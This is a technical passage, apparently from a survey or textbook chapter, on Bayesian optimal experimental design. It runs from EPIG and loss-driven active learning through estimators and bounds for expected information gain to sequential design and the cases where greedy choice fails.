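*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to the "mean marginal information gain" that David MacKay introduced in 1992, which Bickford Smith and colleagues say received little attention afterwards. MacKay measured the average gain over a fixed set of inputs. The 2021 paper also considers a joint version, which starts from BALD and subtracts the information gain that would remain if the experimenter already knew all the labels in a given test set.

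The 2023 experiments that drew attention to EPIG used random forests, small neural networks and Gaussian processes. In a simulated problem with 100,000 unlabelled inputs and a limit of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random choice, and EPIG did well. On three standard tabular datasets, EPIG matched or beat BALD. The gap was widest on images of handwritten digits when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG still did well when the researchers gave it no examples of the target inputs and drew x* from the pool instead. Its drawback in classification is the extra computation needed to repeat the average over parameters for each sampled x*.

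### Criteria built from the loss

EPIG suits a user who judges predictions by log loss. For any other loss, the criterion should be the generalised entropy for that loss, averaged over outcomes. Scoring a design then requires a minimisation inside an average, because the experimenter has to find the best terminal action for every simulated outcome. She can try both actions if there are only two, such as keeping or scrapping a weld, but the search can be too slow when the action is a number or a whole distribution.

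Huang and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on loss-driven active learning, show that a large family of losses makes the search unnecessary. The family uses the *Bregman divergence*, which measures how far a convex function φ lies above its tangent:

D_φ(x, a) = φ(x) − φ(a) − ∇φ(a)·(x − a)

Their theorem covers any loss of the form ℓ(z, a) = w(z) D_φ(T(z), a), where w(z) is a non-negative weight that makes some values of z matter more, and T(z) is a transformation of z. If the averages involved are finite and she is free to report the weighted mean of T(z), the expected loss of the best action is

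h = w̄ ( E_w[φ(T(z))] − φ(E_w[T(z)]) )

Here w̄ is the average weight, and E_w is the average under her beliefs after she multiplies them by w(z) and rescales them to sum to 1.

In the proof, moving the weight into the beliefs turns the expected loss into w̄ E_w[D_φ(T(z), a)]. For any Bregman divergence, the mean E_w[T(z)] minimises this average over a. At the mean, the tangent term averages to zero, which leaves the formula.

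Squared error corresponds to φ(x) = x², T(z) = z and w = 1. Then D_φ(z, a) = z² − a² − 2a(z − a) = (z − a)², and the formula gives the variance, E[z²] − E[z]². If z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and squared errors count three times as much when z is 1, the average weight is 2, the reweighted probability of 1 is 0.75, and h = 2 × (0.75 − 0.75²) = 0.375. A direct calculation of the expected loss from reporting 0.75 gives the same value, 0.5 × 0.75² + 0.5 × 3 × 0.25² = 0.375. With log loss, the formula gives Shannon entropy, and the criterion becomes EPIG.

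For constant weights, the converse also holds under mild conditions, so if the best report is always the posterior mean, the loss is a Bregman divergence. The theorem does not cover absolute error, because its best report is the posterior median.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on a function of one variable, a sine wave with three bumps. A Gaussian process started with three labelled points and chose 25 more. One criterion minimised the expected variance of the predictions. Another weighted errors by e^z, so they counted for more where the function was high. The table gives the average test losses over 25 runs.

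| How the points were chosen | Plain squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.924 | 343.4 |
| Plain variance criterion | 0.345 | 107.1 |
| Weighted variance criterion | 1.587 | 72.1 |

Each criterion did best on its own loss. The weighted criterion did worse than random choice on plain squared error because it neglected the places where the function was low, so designing for the wrong loss can be worse than choosing measurements at random. On house prices, the plain criterion and one matched to a loss that penalizes overestimates more than underestimates again each did best on its own loss, often by a factor of about ten.

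These criteria choose each point as if it were the last measurement. The theorem also applies to a whole plan of measurements, but finding the best plan takes much more computation.

### Learned approximations for other decisions

When the loss has no convenient form, a neural network can learn the inner step. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024) train a transformer on many simulated experiments. One of its outputs proposes the next design, and the other predicts outcomes, which the experimenter uses to compute the best final action. During training, the reward for a design is the improvement in the expected utility of the best decision, including improvements at later steps.

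In a simulated medical task, the network chose which past patients' records to consult before recommending one of four treatments for a new patient. It recommended the right treatment more often than five other methods, including one that chose records for their information about which decision was best. The approach needs a lot of simulated data and training time, and the number of measurements is fixed in advance. If the utility function changes after training, the network's choices could also get worse, a problem an experimenter would avoid by recalculating from the formula.

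*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a network once to approximate the posterior for any design and outcome, then freezes it while searching for a design. In one test, where only the vertical coordinate of a hidden source mattered, designs across a broad horizontal band were nearly optimal, so there were more good designs to choose from than under information gain. *Action-BED* (2026) trains one network to choose designs and another to choose the final action, both on the final loss. With a network trained on information gain alone, the experimenter would still have to work out the actions in a separate stage.

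All these methods assume that whoever acts on the data will choose the best action by the experimenter's standards. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) drops that assumption. Its decision makers follow rules that the experimenter cannot change and may not know, and their interests may conflict with hers. She has to replace the best action in the formula with the action the decision makers would take.

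Good's guarantee that free evidence cannot hurt on average no longer applies. Suppose the weld has a 0.1 probability of a crack, and the inspector loses 0.5 if a cracked weld is kept and 1 if a sound one is scrapped. Her average loss is 0.05 if every weld is kept. If her customer scraps every weld whose X-ray shows a line, a tenth of all welds are sound but get scrapped. Her average loss is then 0.1, so she would do better without the X-ray, even if it were free.

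### Penalising the spread of outcomes

Expected utility is an average, so a design with a high score can still have a good chance of teaching the experimenter very little. Shen and Huan (2026), in *Mean-Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models*, subtract a penalty for variability:

J(ξ) = U(ξ) − λV(ξ)

V(ξ) is the variance of the utility over possible outcomes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The utility here is the information gained from each outcome.

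One test case is a contaminant that spreads without any flow. The expected gain from one sensor is highest in the corners of the square. But a corner sensor provides little information if the source is near the opposite corner, so its gain varies a lot. As λ increases, the best position moves from a corner to the middle of an edge and then inwards. This reduces the variance substantially and the expected gain only modestly.

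In general, a design that maximises J does not maximise expected utility. Expected utility averages the values assigned to individual outcomes, whereas an outcome's contribution to J depends on how far it is from the average. J and expected utility rank designs the same way when the gain has a Gaussian distribution and the experimenter's utility for a gain u is −e^(−2λu). This does not apply to Shen and Huan's two-sensor problem, where the distribution of gains had several peaks.

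The difference can make a search score worse than no search, even when the search is free and certain to be informative. Suppose that a lost object is equally likely to be in any of 100 places, and she can search one of them at no cost. She finds it with probability 0.01, gaining 4.6 nats, and otherwise gains 0.01 nats by ruling out one place. The mean gain is 0.056 nats and the variance is 0.209, so J is negative for any λ above 0.27, whereas not searching scores zero.

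Shen and Huan acknowledge that their criterion is not a *coherent* risk measure and say they chose it because it is easy to compute. A coherent measure, such as the average gain over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, never ranks an experiment above one that does better in every case, so it would let her search.

But even a coherent measure can favour discarding data. The reading discussed earlier identifies θ one time in three and otherwise leaves beliefs unchanged, so its average gain over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is zero. Learning only whether the reading exceeded 2 always brings 0.082 bits. The measure therefore favours this cruder result, even though she could have worked it out from the full reading. Shen and Huan's criterion also favours the cruder result once λ exceeds about 1.13, with gains measured in bits.

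The trouble comes from treating the amount of information as the thing at risk. An experimenter who fears a bad result usually fears a bad final decision, which she can express in the terminal loss, for example by using the fourth power of the error instead of its square so that large errors count for more. She is still maximising expected utility, so free evidence cannot lower it and she never gains by discarding part of a reading.

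## Computing and maximising the expected utility

Outside a few special cases, such as linear Gaussian models, the expected utility of a design has no exact formula. The experimenter has to estimate it by simulating experiments on a computer, for enough designs to find a good one.

Some utilities, such as the averaged trace of the Fisher information, are easy to estimate by simulation, but information gain is harder. To estimate the averaged trace, the experimenter draws values of θ from the prior, computes the trace at each and takes the mean. The typical error falls as one over the square root of the number of draws, so quadrupling the number of draws halves it.

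### Why plain simulation fails for information gain

The most convenient form for simulation is

EIG(ξ) = E[ log p(y | θ, ξ) − log p(y | ξ) ]

with θ drawn from the prior and y from the likelihood. The model supplies the first logarithm directly. The second needs the predictive density p(y | ξ), which is a different average over the prior for every simulated y. The log of an unknown average therefore sits inside another average.

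She can estimate the inner average by simulation too, but the logarithm turns random errors into a systematic one. Suppose her estimate is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the true value. The estimate is right on average, but its logarithm is too low by 0.69 half the time and too high by 0.41 the other half, so the logarithm is too low by 0.14 on average. The formula subtracts this logarithm, so her estimate of the information gain is too high on average.

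Estimating the value of an experiment has the same problem, with a minimum in place of the logarithm. If the experimenter uses the same small sample of simulated truths to pick the best final action and to score it, the action looks better than it is.

### Nested Monte Carlo

The standard method, *nested Monte Carlo*, accepts this bias and makes it small. For one design ξ it works as follows:

1. Draw θₙ from the prior and simulate an outcome yₙ from p(y | θₙ, ξ).
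2. Draw M fresh values θ′ from the prior and average the likelihood of yₙ over them. Call the result p̂(yₙ).
3. Record log p(yₙ | θₙ, ξ) − log p̂(yₙ).
4. Repeat the first three steps N times and average the recorded numbers.

This takes N(M + 1) evaluations of the likelihood. *Fast Bayesian experimental design* (2017) multiplies that count by the computing work for one simulator run, which increases as the simulator divides space and time more finely.

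The bias comes from the relative error δ of the inner average, defined by p̂ = p(1 + δ). This error has mean zero and variance v/M, where v is the variance of p(y | θ′)/p(y) over draws of θ′. Since −log(1 + δ) is approximately −δ + δ²/2, the recorded value of −log p̂ is too high by about v/(2M) on average.

In the simple case y = θ + noise, where θ and the noise are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the true gain is ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats. For a given y, v equals (2/√3)·e^(y²/6) − 1. Its average over the predictive distribution of y is 1, so the leading bias is 1/(2M). With M = 10, the method overstates the gain by about 0.05 nats, or 14 per cent. With a single inner draw, the average estimate is 1 nat, nearly three times the true value.

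The random error depends mainly on N. In this example the recorded numbers have a variance of about 0.5 when M is large, so the mean squared error is roughly 0.5/N + 1/(4M²). For a fixed product NM, the error is smallest when M = √N.

| Likelihood evaluations (about) | N | M | Typical error (nats) | Typical error if p(y) were known (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
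| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.0087 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.00087 | 0.00002 |

A tenfold gain in accuracy requires a thousand times as many evaluations, instead of the usual hundred. Huan and colleagues give the general result that the mean squared error falls only as the total number of evaluations to the power −2/3.

The bias is largest for precise experiments. In linear Gaussian models the average of v is e^(2·EIG) − 1, where EIG is in nats. An experiment with a true gain of 4.6 nats, such as one whose noise is a hundredth as wide as the prior, has a leading bias of about 5,000/M. Reducing that to 0.05 would take roughly 100,000 inner draws, because very few draws from the prior land near the values of θ that could have produced the outcome. If none do, the computer may round the inner average to zero, and its logarithm is then minus infinity.

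By the same formula, the bias rises with the gain and so leaves the order of the designs unchanged. This is no longer guaranteed when she wants information about only some of the parameters, because she then has to estimate a second inner average, over the nuisance parameters. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) points out that the bias is then the difference between two positive amounts and can have either sign. Huan and colleagues reproduce a four-parameter example in which this bias hides the best design, even though the model is linear and Gaussian.

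### Cheaper and more accurate inner averages

If an experiment has only a few possible outcomes, the experimenter can list them all instead of simulating them. She draws N values of θ, averages the probability of each outcome over them, and computes the gain as predictive entropy minus noise entropy. The weld X-ray has two outcomes, and the same draws serve for both, so there is no inner loop. The remaining bias shrinks as 1/N. According to Rainforth and colleagues, active learning with classifiers relies heavily on this method, which limits it to a modest number of classes. The list also grows quickly when readings are combined, since twenty yes-or-no readings have 1,048,576 joint outcomes.

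In *importance sampling*, she draws the inner θ′ from a *proposal* distribution q(θ | y) instead of the prior. The proposal concentrates on values that could have produced y, and she corrects for the change by weighting each likelihood by p(θ′)/q(θ′ | y). If q were the exact posterior, every weighted likelihood would equal p(y), by Bayes' rule, and a single draw would be enough. A rough proposal also helps. In the example, where the posterior has variance 0.5, a Gaussian proposal with the right centre but twice that variance reduces the leading bias from 0.5/M to 0.077/M. A proposal that is too narrow can make the estimate unreliable, because an occasional draw far from its centre gets an enormous weight. If its variance is half the posterior's or less, the variance of the weights is infinite.

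She can use a *Laplace approximation* to find a good proposal. For each simulated outcome, she finds the posterior's peak and fits a Gaussian whose width matches the curvature there. *Fast Bayesian experimental design* uses this Gaussian as the proposal, so the estimate still converges to the true gain as N and M grow. This requires an optimisation for every outcome, though Huan and colleagues report a shortcut that centres the Gaussian on the θₙ that generated the outcome.

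Other methods replace the posterior with the Gaussian and drop the inner loop. This is much faster, but more simulation cannot remove the error from the approximation. The Gaussian is a poor approximation when a single sensor gives little more than the distance to a contaminant source, because the posterior for the source's location is then shaped like a ring.

*Multilevel* methods estimate the bias and remove it. She computes the recorded number with all 2M inner draws, then with each half of them, and subtracts the average of the two half results from the full one. The difference estimates how much the answer changes when M doubles. Adding these corrections for every doubling to the estimate at some small M₀ gives the answer for infinite M.

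She cannot compute infinitely many corrections, but she can choose one at random and divide it by the probability of choosing it, which gives the right total on average. Rainforth and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind that Goda and colleagues published in 2022. The probability of choosing the ℓ-th doubling is proportional to 2^(−τℓ), with τ between 1 and 2. Long calculations are rare enough when τ is above 1 to keep the average amount of computation finite, and common enough when τ is below 2 to keep the variance finite in most problems. With τ = 1.25, 58 per cent of the calculations use only M₀ inner draws, and the average number of inner draws is 3.6 times M₀.

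The error then falls as one over the square root of the amount of computation, as in ordinary simulation. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) shows that the nested method, by comparison, needs about ε⁻² outer draws with ε⁻¹ inner draws each to reach an accuracy of ε.

A related method corrects a few accurate calculations with many faster, less accurate ones. *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain* (2025) averaged the results over 41 designs and projected that its combinations of models would reduce the variance of the estimate by factors of 6.6 to 18.3 relative to nested Monte Carlo with the accurate model alone.

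### Bounds on the gain

Nested Monte Carlo estimates p(y) from scratch for every simulated outcome, although similar outcomes have similar probabilities. A *variational* method instead fits one function to all the outcomes and uses it to calculate a bound on the gain. Fitting the function and averaging the result are separate steps, so their computing times add instead of multiplying.

The derivation of the best-known lower bound is short. Let q(θ | y) be any probability distribution over θ that depends on y, and start from

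EIG = E[ log ( p(θ | y) / p(θ) ) ]

Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm splits the average into two:

EIG = E[ log ( q(θ | y) / p(θ) ) ] + E[ log ( p(θ | y) / q(θ | y) ) ]

For each y, the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and q. It cannot be negative. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log(q/p) under the posterior p is at most the log of the average of q/p. That average is at most 1, because q is a probability distribution, so the average of log(q/p) is at most zero and the average of log(p/q) is at least zero. Dropping the term leaves

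EIG ≥ E[ log q(θ | y) ] − E[ log p(θ) ]

The two sides are equal when q is the exact posterior. She therefore picks a family of distributions for q, such as Gaussians whose mean depends on y, or distributions defined by a neural network, and adjusts q within that family to make the right side as large as possible. In the example, a q with the correct mean, y/2, but variance 1 instead of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.25 nats. This is 0.097 nats below the true value, and the difference is the divergence that the derivation dropped.

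Approximating p(y) instead of the posterior gives an upper bound on the gain. For any distribution q(y), the average of log p(y | θ) − log q(y) is at least the true gain. If q(y) has variance 3 instead of the correct 2, the upper bound is 0.383 nats, so the two rough approximations together show that the gain is between 0.25 and 0.383 nats.

Huan and colleagues show such a pair of bounds for Mössbauer spectroscopy, which measures how a material absorbs gamma rays. The bounds approach the gain as the number of simulations grows. The nested Monte Carlo estimate still appeared too high after 1.58 million samples, 100 to 10,000 times as many as the bounds used.

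The average result of nested Monte Carlo is an upper bound on the expected information gain. Including θₙ, the value that generated the outcome, in the inner average turns it into a lower bound, known as a *contrastive* bound. If the inner average has L terms, it is at least 1/L times the likelihood of θₙ, because that likelihood is one of the terms. The logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood to the average therefore can't exceed log L, so estimating a gain of 10 nats would take more than 22,000 terms. Drawing the other values from a good proposal distribution removes this limit.

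Tsilifis, Ghanem and Hajali (2015), in *Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound*, avoid the nested logarithm in a different way. When the noise is Gaussian and the same for every design, only the predictive entropy matters, and it is at least −log ∫ p(y | ξ)² dy. She can estimate this integral without bias by simulating outcomes and averaging their likelihoods under independent draws of θ. The best design by this criterion has the smallest integral. In the example the bound is 0.193 nats, well below the exact 0.347. But whenever the predictive distribution is Gaussian, the gap is 0.153 nats per reading, so the bound still ranks designs correctly. Tsilifis and colleagues used it to choose five monitoring locations at a polluted site, to learn how easily fluids move through the soil.

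### Models that can only be simulated

Some models are programs that produce random outcomes whose probabilities can't be calculated. For instance, an epidemic simulator may reach the same number of cases through an enormous number of chains of infection. Nested Monte Carlo can't be used with these models because its inner loop needs the likelihood.

The lower bound with q(θ | y) still works. The experimenter simulates many pairs of θ and y and trains q to give high probability to the θ that produced each y. The prior term is the same for every design, so she can leave it out when she only wants to rank designs. If there are nuisance parameters, she trains q to predict only the others.

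The experimenter can also estimate the expected information gain by training a classifier to tell genuine pairs of θ and y from shuffled ones, in which each θ comes with an outcome from a different simulation. If there are equally many of each, a perfect classifier's odds that a pair is genuine equal p(y | θ)/p(y). The average log of these odds over genuine pairs is the expected information gain. For the weld X-ray, the odds are 5 for a cracked weld with a dark line, 0.56 for a sound weld with a line, and 1.11 for a sound weld with a clean image. These combinations have probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 among genuine pairs, so the average base-2 logarithm is 0.269 bits, the same as before.

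Errors in a trained classifier's odds can make the estimate too high or too low. Researchers have therefore built lower bounds that use a trained function, called a *critic*, in place of the likelihood. Some of these bounds can approach the true gain with a good critic, but their estimates vary widely when the gain is large, according to Huan and colleagues. The contrastive versions vary less but cannot exceed the log of the number of terms.

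### Searching for the best design

With a short list of candidate designs, the experimenter can estimate the expected utility of each and choose the one with the highest estimate. Random error in the estimates can make the wrong design look best, but using the same draws of θ for every candidate reduces this risk. An unusually informative θ then tends to raise all the scores together, so the estimated differences between designs are more reliable.

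Scoring every design is impractical when the list is long. Choosing 15 blood-sampling times, each from 100 possible times, gives 10³⁰ combinations if repeats are allowed and order counts. *Coordinate exchange* varies one time while holding the other 14 fixed, keeps the best value, and moves on to the next, until no single change helps. It needs far fewer evaluations, but it can stop at a design where improvement requires changing two times at once, so people usually run it from several starting points. When the design has only a few settings, another option is Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores so far to choose which design to score next.

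If the candidates are separate readings, such as possible sensor sites, she can add them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the joint information gain. Choosing 10 sites out of 100 this way takes 955 evaluations, compared with about 17 trillion to check every possible set. She still fixes all 10 sites before she takes any reading. If the readings' errors are independent given θ, each extra site adds less the more sites she already has. A theorem that Huan and colleagues trace to Nemhauser and colleagues (1978) then guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best achievable gain, provided that she can calculate the gains exactly. The guarantee can fail if the errors are correlated.

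For continuous settings, gradients are usually more efficient because they show which way to move every setting at once. The simulated outcomes depend on the design, so the gradient has to account for how they change with it. In the decay problem she can write the reading as e^(−θt) plus a noise value drawn in advance. If she moves the time t slightly with θ and the noise fixed, the reading changes at the rate −θ·e^(−θt), and the chain rule gives the change in the estimated gain. In *stochastic gradient ascent*, she takes a small step in the direction that increases the estimate, makes new draws and repeats. If she cannot differentiate the simulator, she can compare the estimates at two nearby designs, moving all the settings at once in a random direction. Tsilifis and colleagues searched this way because it takes only two evaluations per step, however many settings there are.

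Gradients of a biased estimate lead to the wrong design. The multilevel scheme solves this by giving unbiased gradients. Rainforth and colleagues noted that nobody had yet compared it with variational methods in practice.

The variational answer is to adjust the design and the bound together. Suppose the reading is y = ξθ + noise, where she can set the sensitivity ξ anywhere from 0 to 1 and both variances are 1. Let q be a Gaussian with mean by and variance s. The lower bound is

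½ − ½ ln s − [ (1 − bξ)² + b² ] / (2s)

At the starting values b = 0 and s = 1, the bound is zero. Its slope with respect to ξ is also zero, because q does not depend on the reading, so a better reading cannot raise the bound. Its slope with respect to b is ξ. If ξ starts at 0.2, the first step therefore raises b, and increasing ξ then raises the bound too. The ascent ends at ξ = 1, b = 0.5 and s = 0.5, where the bound equals the true gain of 0.347 nats. If ξ starts at exactly zero, neither b nor ξ ever changes.

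The bound has to be a lower bound, because a bad approximation makes an upper bound larger, so maximising an upper bound over designs would favour those for which the approximation is bad. With a lower bound, a bad approximation can only make a design look worse than it is. Maximising the lower bound can still miss the best design if q fits some designs better than others. The same joint training can also produce a rule that chooses each design from earlier outcomes.

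### Why discrete and high-dimensional designs stay hard

Gradients do not exist when the options are discrete, such as two drugs or twelve ways of loading a test specimen. One remedy is to give each option a fractional weight, optimise the weights and then round them. Rounding works well for some criteria in linear models, where there are proven limits on the loss it causes. Rainforth and colleagues regard the discrete case as an open problem for general information gain.

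The utility of a design with many continuous settings has gradients, but it can also have many local maxima, and the search may end at any of them. Such designs also tend to include many readings, so the information gain is large, which is when nested Monte Carlo is most biased and contrastive bounds reach their limit. Huan and colleagues describe a partial remedy that uses only a few combinations of the parameters. In a linear Gaussian model the gain is ½ Σ ln(1 + λᵢ) nats, summed over independent combinations, where λᵢ is the ratio of the precision that the data give combination i to its prior precision. In many physical problems most of the λᵢ are close to zero, and the experimenter can ignore them.

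Some experiments have a control that varies continuously, such as the rate at which a chemist feeds a reactor. Efficient methods for optimising such controls need a criterion that adds up over time. Information gain does, but each reading's contribution depends on what the earlier ones revealed. *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* replaces these contributions with approximations that do not depend on the actual readings. The simplest treats every reading as if it were the first, so it counts the same information repeatedly. For two readings of θ with noise variance 1, it gives 0.693 nats instead of the true 0.549. A better version narrows the prior as Fisher information accumulates, and it is exact for linear Gaussian models. Its calculations use a fixed grid of parameter values, which restricts it to problems with few unknowns.

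### Expensive simulators

When one run of a simulator takes minutes or hours, the number of runs matters most. An older approach replaces the simulator with a fast approximation, such as a polynomial fitted to some of its runs. Two methods from 2026 keep the simulator and try to use each run more than once.

Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, choose from a finite list of designs. They run the simulator once for each pair of θ and design, and use the results for both the outer and the inner average. They exclude the θ that generated each outcome from that outcome's inner average. This gives the upward bias of nested Monte Carlo, which usually grows with the gain and so exaggerates the differences between good designs, whereas including that θ would give the contrastive lower bound, which compresses them.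 They also add 100 different noise values to each run, which takes almost no extra computation.

Their algorithm starts with eight draws of θ for every design and adds eight more in each round. It estimates the probability that each design is worse than the current leader by resampling the results. If that probability exceeds 0.99 in three consecutive rounds, it drops the design, and it stops when one is left. They tested it on four problems:

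| Problem | Unknowns | Designs | Reduction in simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial linear model | 100 | 10 | about 100 times |
| Drug concentration in blood | 3 | 15 sampling schedules | more than 10 times |
| Ventilated human lung | 6 | 4 pressure protocols | about 100 times |
| Metal specimen that deforms permanently | 7 | 12 ways of loading | about 2.5 times |

The first three figures compare the full method with one that reuses runs less carefully and spends the same effort on every design. The last compares it with a method that has every improvement except the elimination of designs, so it best measures what elimination alone contributes. In all 1,000 trials of each problem, the algorithm picked the reference design.

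That reference is reliable for the first problem, which has an exact answer, and for the lung, where a million simulations put the best protocol at between 7.34 and 7.36 nats and the next at between 7.13 and 7.14. It is much less reliable for the metal specimen. With 1,000 simulations, the lower bound for the best loading is 6.7 nats, close to its limit of ln 1,000 = 6.9, and the upper estimate is 26.2. Both estimates rank the same design first but differ on the second, whose gain could be as high as 17.7 nats by the upper estimate. The trials also used the same 1,000 simulations as the reference, so they show that the algorithm reproduces the reference with little computation but don't test whether the reference is right.

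Yang, Dong and Wu (2026), in *Grouped Geometric Pooled Posterior via Ensemble Kalman Methods*, work with continuous designs and improve the proposals for importance sampling. A separate proposal for each simulated outcome is accurate but needs new simulator runs each time, while a single shared proposal fits unusual outcomes badly. Yang, Dong and Wu sort the outcomes into groups with similar posteriors and build one proposal for each group. They draw from it with ensemble Kalman inversion, which shifts a set of prior draws towards values that would explain the data. The shift uses only the simulator's outputs for the original draws, so extra groups require no extra runs at this stage.

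They tested their method on finding a contaminant source in a flow, using a simulator with an error that the experimenter also had to correct. When the error was one wrong number, their method needed 540 runs, compared with 2,700 for a method that treats each outcome separately and 36,360 for one that draws its proposals with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that generates samples. All three methods chose similar designs and found the source.

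In a harder version of the problem, a neural network with 37 parameters corrected the shape of the source. The new method took 25,000 runs, of which 5,000 simulated the outcomes, 5,000 built the proposals and 15,000 evaluated the three groups' draws at the chosen design. Yang, Dong and Wu give figures of 600,000 and 1,000,000 runs for the other two methods. However, a modified version of the separate method took only 30,000 by replacing thousands of random outcomes with 200 grid points, which is possible only because each reading in this problem is a single number. The new method therefore took 17 per cent fewer runs than the best alternative, and the difference should be larger for experiments that record many numbers at once. It also calculates its weights as if the shifted draws were exact samples from the group's proposal, which is true only for linear models with Gaussian noise and very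 large ensembles.

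## Choosing measurements in sequence

An experimenter who takes several measurements can often see each result before she chooses the next measurement. Suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a test shows, without error, whether θ is above a threshold she sets. She can run at most two tests.

If she has to set both thresholds in advance, she should put them at one third and two thirds. The answers then place θ in one of three equally likely intervals, which gives her log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If she sees the first answer before setting the second threshold, she can test at one half and then in the middle of whichever half remains. That gives her 2 bits, the most that two yes-or-no answers can provide. With ten tests, fixed thresholds give 3.5 bits and adaptive ones give 10.

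In a *fixed* plan, the experimenter chooses every design before seeing any outcomes. In *greedy* design, she picks each measurement as if it were the last, updates her beliefs, and picks again. A *design policy* is a rule that maps all past designs and outcomes to the next design, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility over the whole experiment. Huan and colleagues explain that a fixed plan coordinates the measurements but doesn't use feedback, while greedy design uses feedback but doesn't look ahead. Both are policies, so the best policy has at least as high an expected utility as either.

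Greedy design is the best policy for the threshold tests only because the experimenter sees each answer before choosing the next threshold. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) mentions the related puzzle of cutting a line into equal pieces with two cuts. Someone who starts with the best single cut, in the middle, can no longer divide the line into equal thirds. Similarly, an experimenter who picked two thresholds greedily without seeing any answers would get 1.5 bits, instead of the 1.585 bits she would get from thresholds at one third and two thirds.

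### The backward recursion

To find the best policy, she starts from the end. Let p stand for her current beliefs about θ, and h(p) for their generalised entropy, the loss she expects if she acts at once. If she can take at most T measurements, then after the last one

V_T(p) = h(p)

and at every earlier stage

V_t(p) = min { h(p), min over ξ of [ c(ξ) + E_y V_{t+1}(p_{ξ,y}) ] }

Here V_t(p) is the lowest expected total of future costs and final loss that she can achieve after t measurements, c(ξ) is the cost of design ξ, and p_{ξ,y} is her beliefs after she runs ξ and sees y. The first option in the braces is to stop and act. The second is to take one more measurement and continue optimally from her updated beliefs. The equation is a *Bellman recursion*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Greedy design replaces V_{t+1} with h, as if she always had to act after the next measurement.

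With Shannon entropy in place of h and no costs, the recursion maximises the expected total information about θ. Expected gains add up under any policy, so the experimenter can calculate the information gained once at the end or after every measurement. Huan and colleagues point out that calculating it at the end takes one calculation per simulated experiment, but gives late feedback to a program that has to learn good early choices.

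The recursion is short, but it requires V_t for every set of beliefs she might reach. Suppose she runs ten tests, choosing each from the same ten yes-or-no tests, with repeats allowed. Each step has 20 possible combinations of test and answer, so there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible histories. If the order of the results doesn't matter, many histories lead to the same beliefs, which leaves about 20 million cases. With twenty measurements, that rises to 69 billion. With continuous readings, the number is infinite. Greedy design evaluates only the ten available tests at each step.

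Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, replace the exact V_t with a simple formula based on a few features of the beliefs. They simulate experiments, fit the formula by regression from the last stage back to the first, and repeat, so that the fit is most accurate for the beliefs that good policies tend to reach. The method reproduced the exact answer in a linear Gaussian problem and located a contaminant source better than fixed and greedy plans did. The experimenter still has to compute a posterior after every reading.

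### When adapting gains nothing

In a linear model with known Gaussian noise, the posterior covariance depends on the designs but not on the readings. If the criterion depends only on this covariance, as information gain and expected squared error do, adapting to the readings gives no advantage over fixing the best list of designs in advance. An adaptive policy may run different lists of designs for different readings, but each list has a fixed score. The policy's expected score is an average of these scores, so it cannot exceed the score of the best list.

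The argument holds only if all its conditions are met. If she doesn't know the noise variance, she can use early readings to judge how many more she needs. If she must finally decide whether θ exceeds some limit, the expected loss depends on the posterior mean as well as the variance, and a first reading far from the limit can make a second one pointless. In a nonlinear model such as the decaying signal, the best time for a reading depends on the rate, so she should use what she has learned about the rate to choose when to measure next.

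### Where greedy choice fails

Someone has tossed two fair coins, and an experimenter wants to know whether they landed differently. She can make two measurements. For each, she can either look at one coin or use an instrument that indicates whether the coins differ and is right 60 per cent of the time.

Looking at one coin gains her 0 bits, because the other coin is equally likely to match it or not. A direct reading gains 0.029 bits, so under greedy design she takes one. Looking at one coin would still gain nothing after that, so she takes a second direct reading. The two readings together gain 0.057 bits, and she answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. Looking at both coins instead would gain the full 1 bit, so she would always answer correctly. With direct readings alone, she would need about 65 to be right 95 per cent of the time.

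The recursion finds the better plan. Suppose each measurement adds 0.05 to the loss and a wrong answer adds 1. After she has seen one coin, stopping has an expected loss of 0.5, while looking at the other coin adds 0.05 and lets her answer without error, so the lowest expected further loss is 0.05. After one direct reading, her best option is to stop, with an expected loss of 0.4. From the start, the expected total loss is therefore 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 if she looks at a coin, 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 if she takes a direct reading, and 0.5 if she guesses immediately. Greedy design takes the direct reading, for an expected loss of 0.45.

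The same failure occurs in ordinary laboratory work, as with the chemist who has a precise balance with an unknown offset and a coarse balance with none. If she takes two readings and picks each for its immediate information about the weight, she uses the coarse balance twice and gains 0.80 nats. If she first reads the precise balance with nothing on it, she learns nothing about the weight, but she can correct for the offset in the second reading. The two readings together gain 1.11 nats. Because this model is linear and Gaussian, she doesn't need feedback from the first reading to choose the second, but she does need to plan them together.

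Sometimes an experimenter needs both feedback and planning. Suppose a file holding 16 random bits is in one of eight drawers, and two dials each show a random number from 0 to 15. She can make two measurements and wants to learn as much as possible about the file's location, its contents and the dial numbers. Reading a dial gains 4 bits, and reading a label that identifies the file's drawer gains 3. Opening a drawer at random gains 2.54 bits on average, because it is empty seven times in eight. Greedy design therefore chooses the two dials, for a total of 8 bits, but the best policy is to read the label and then open the right drawer, for 19.

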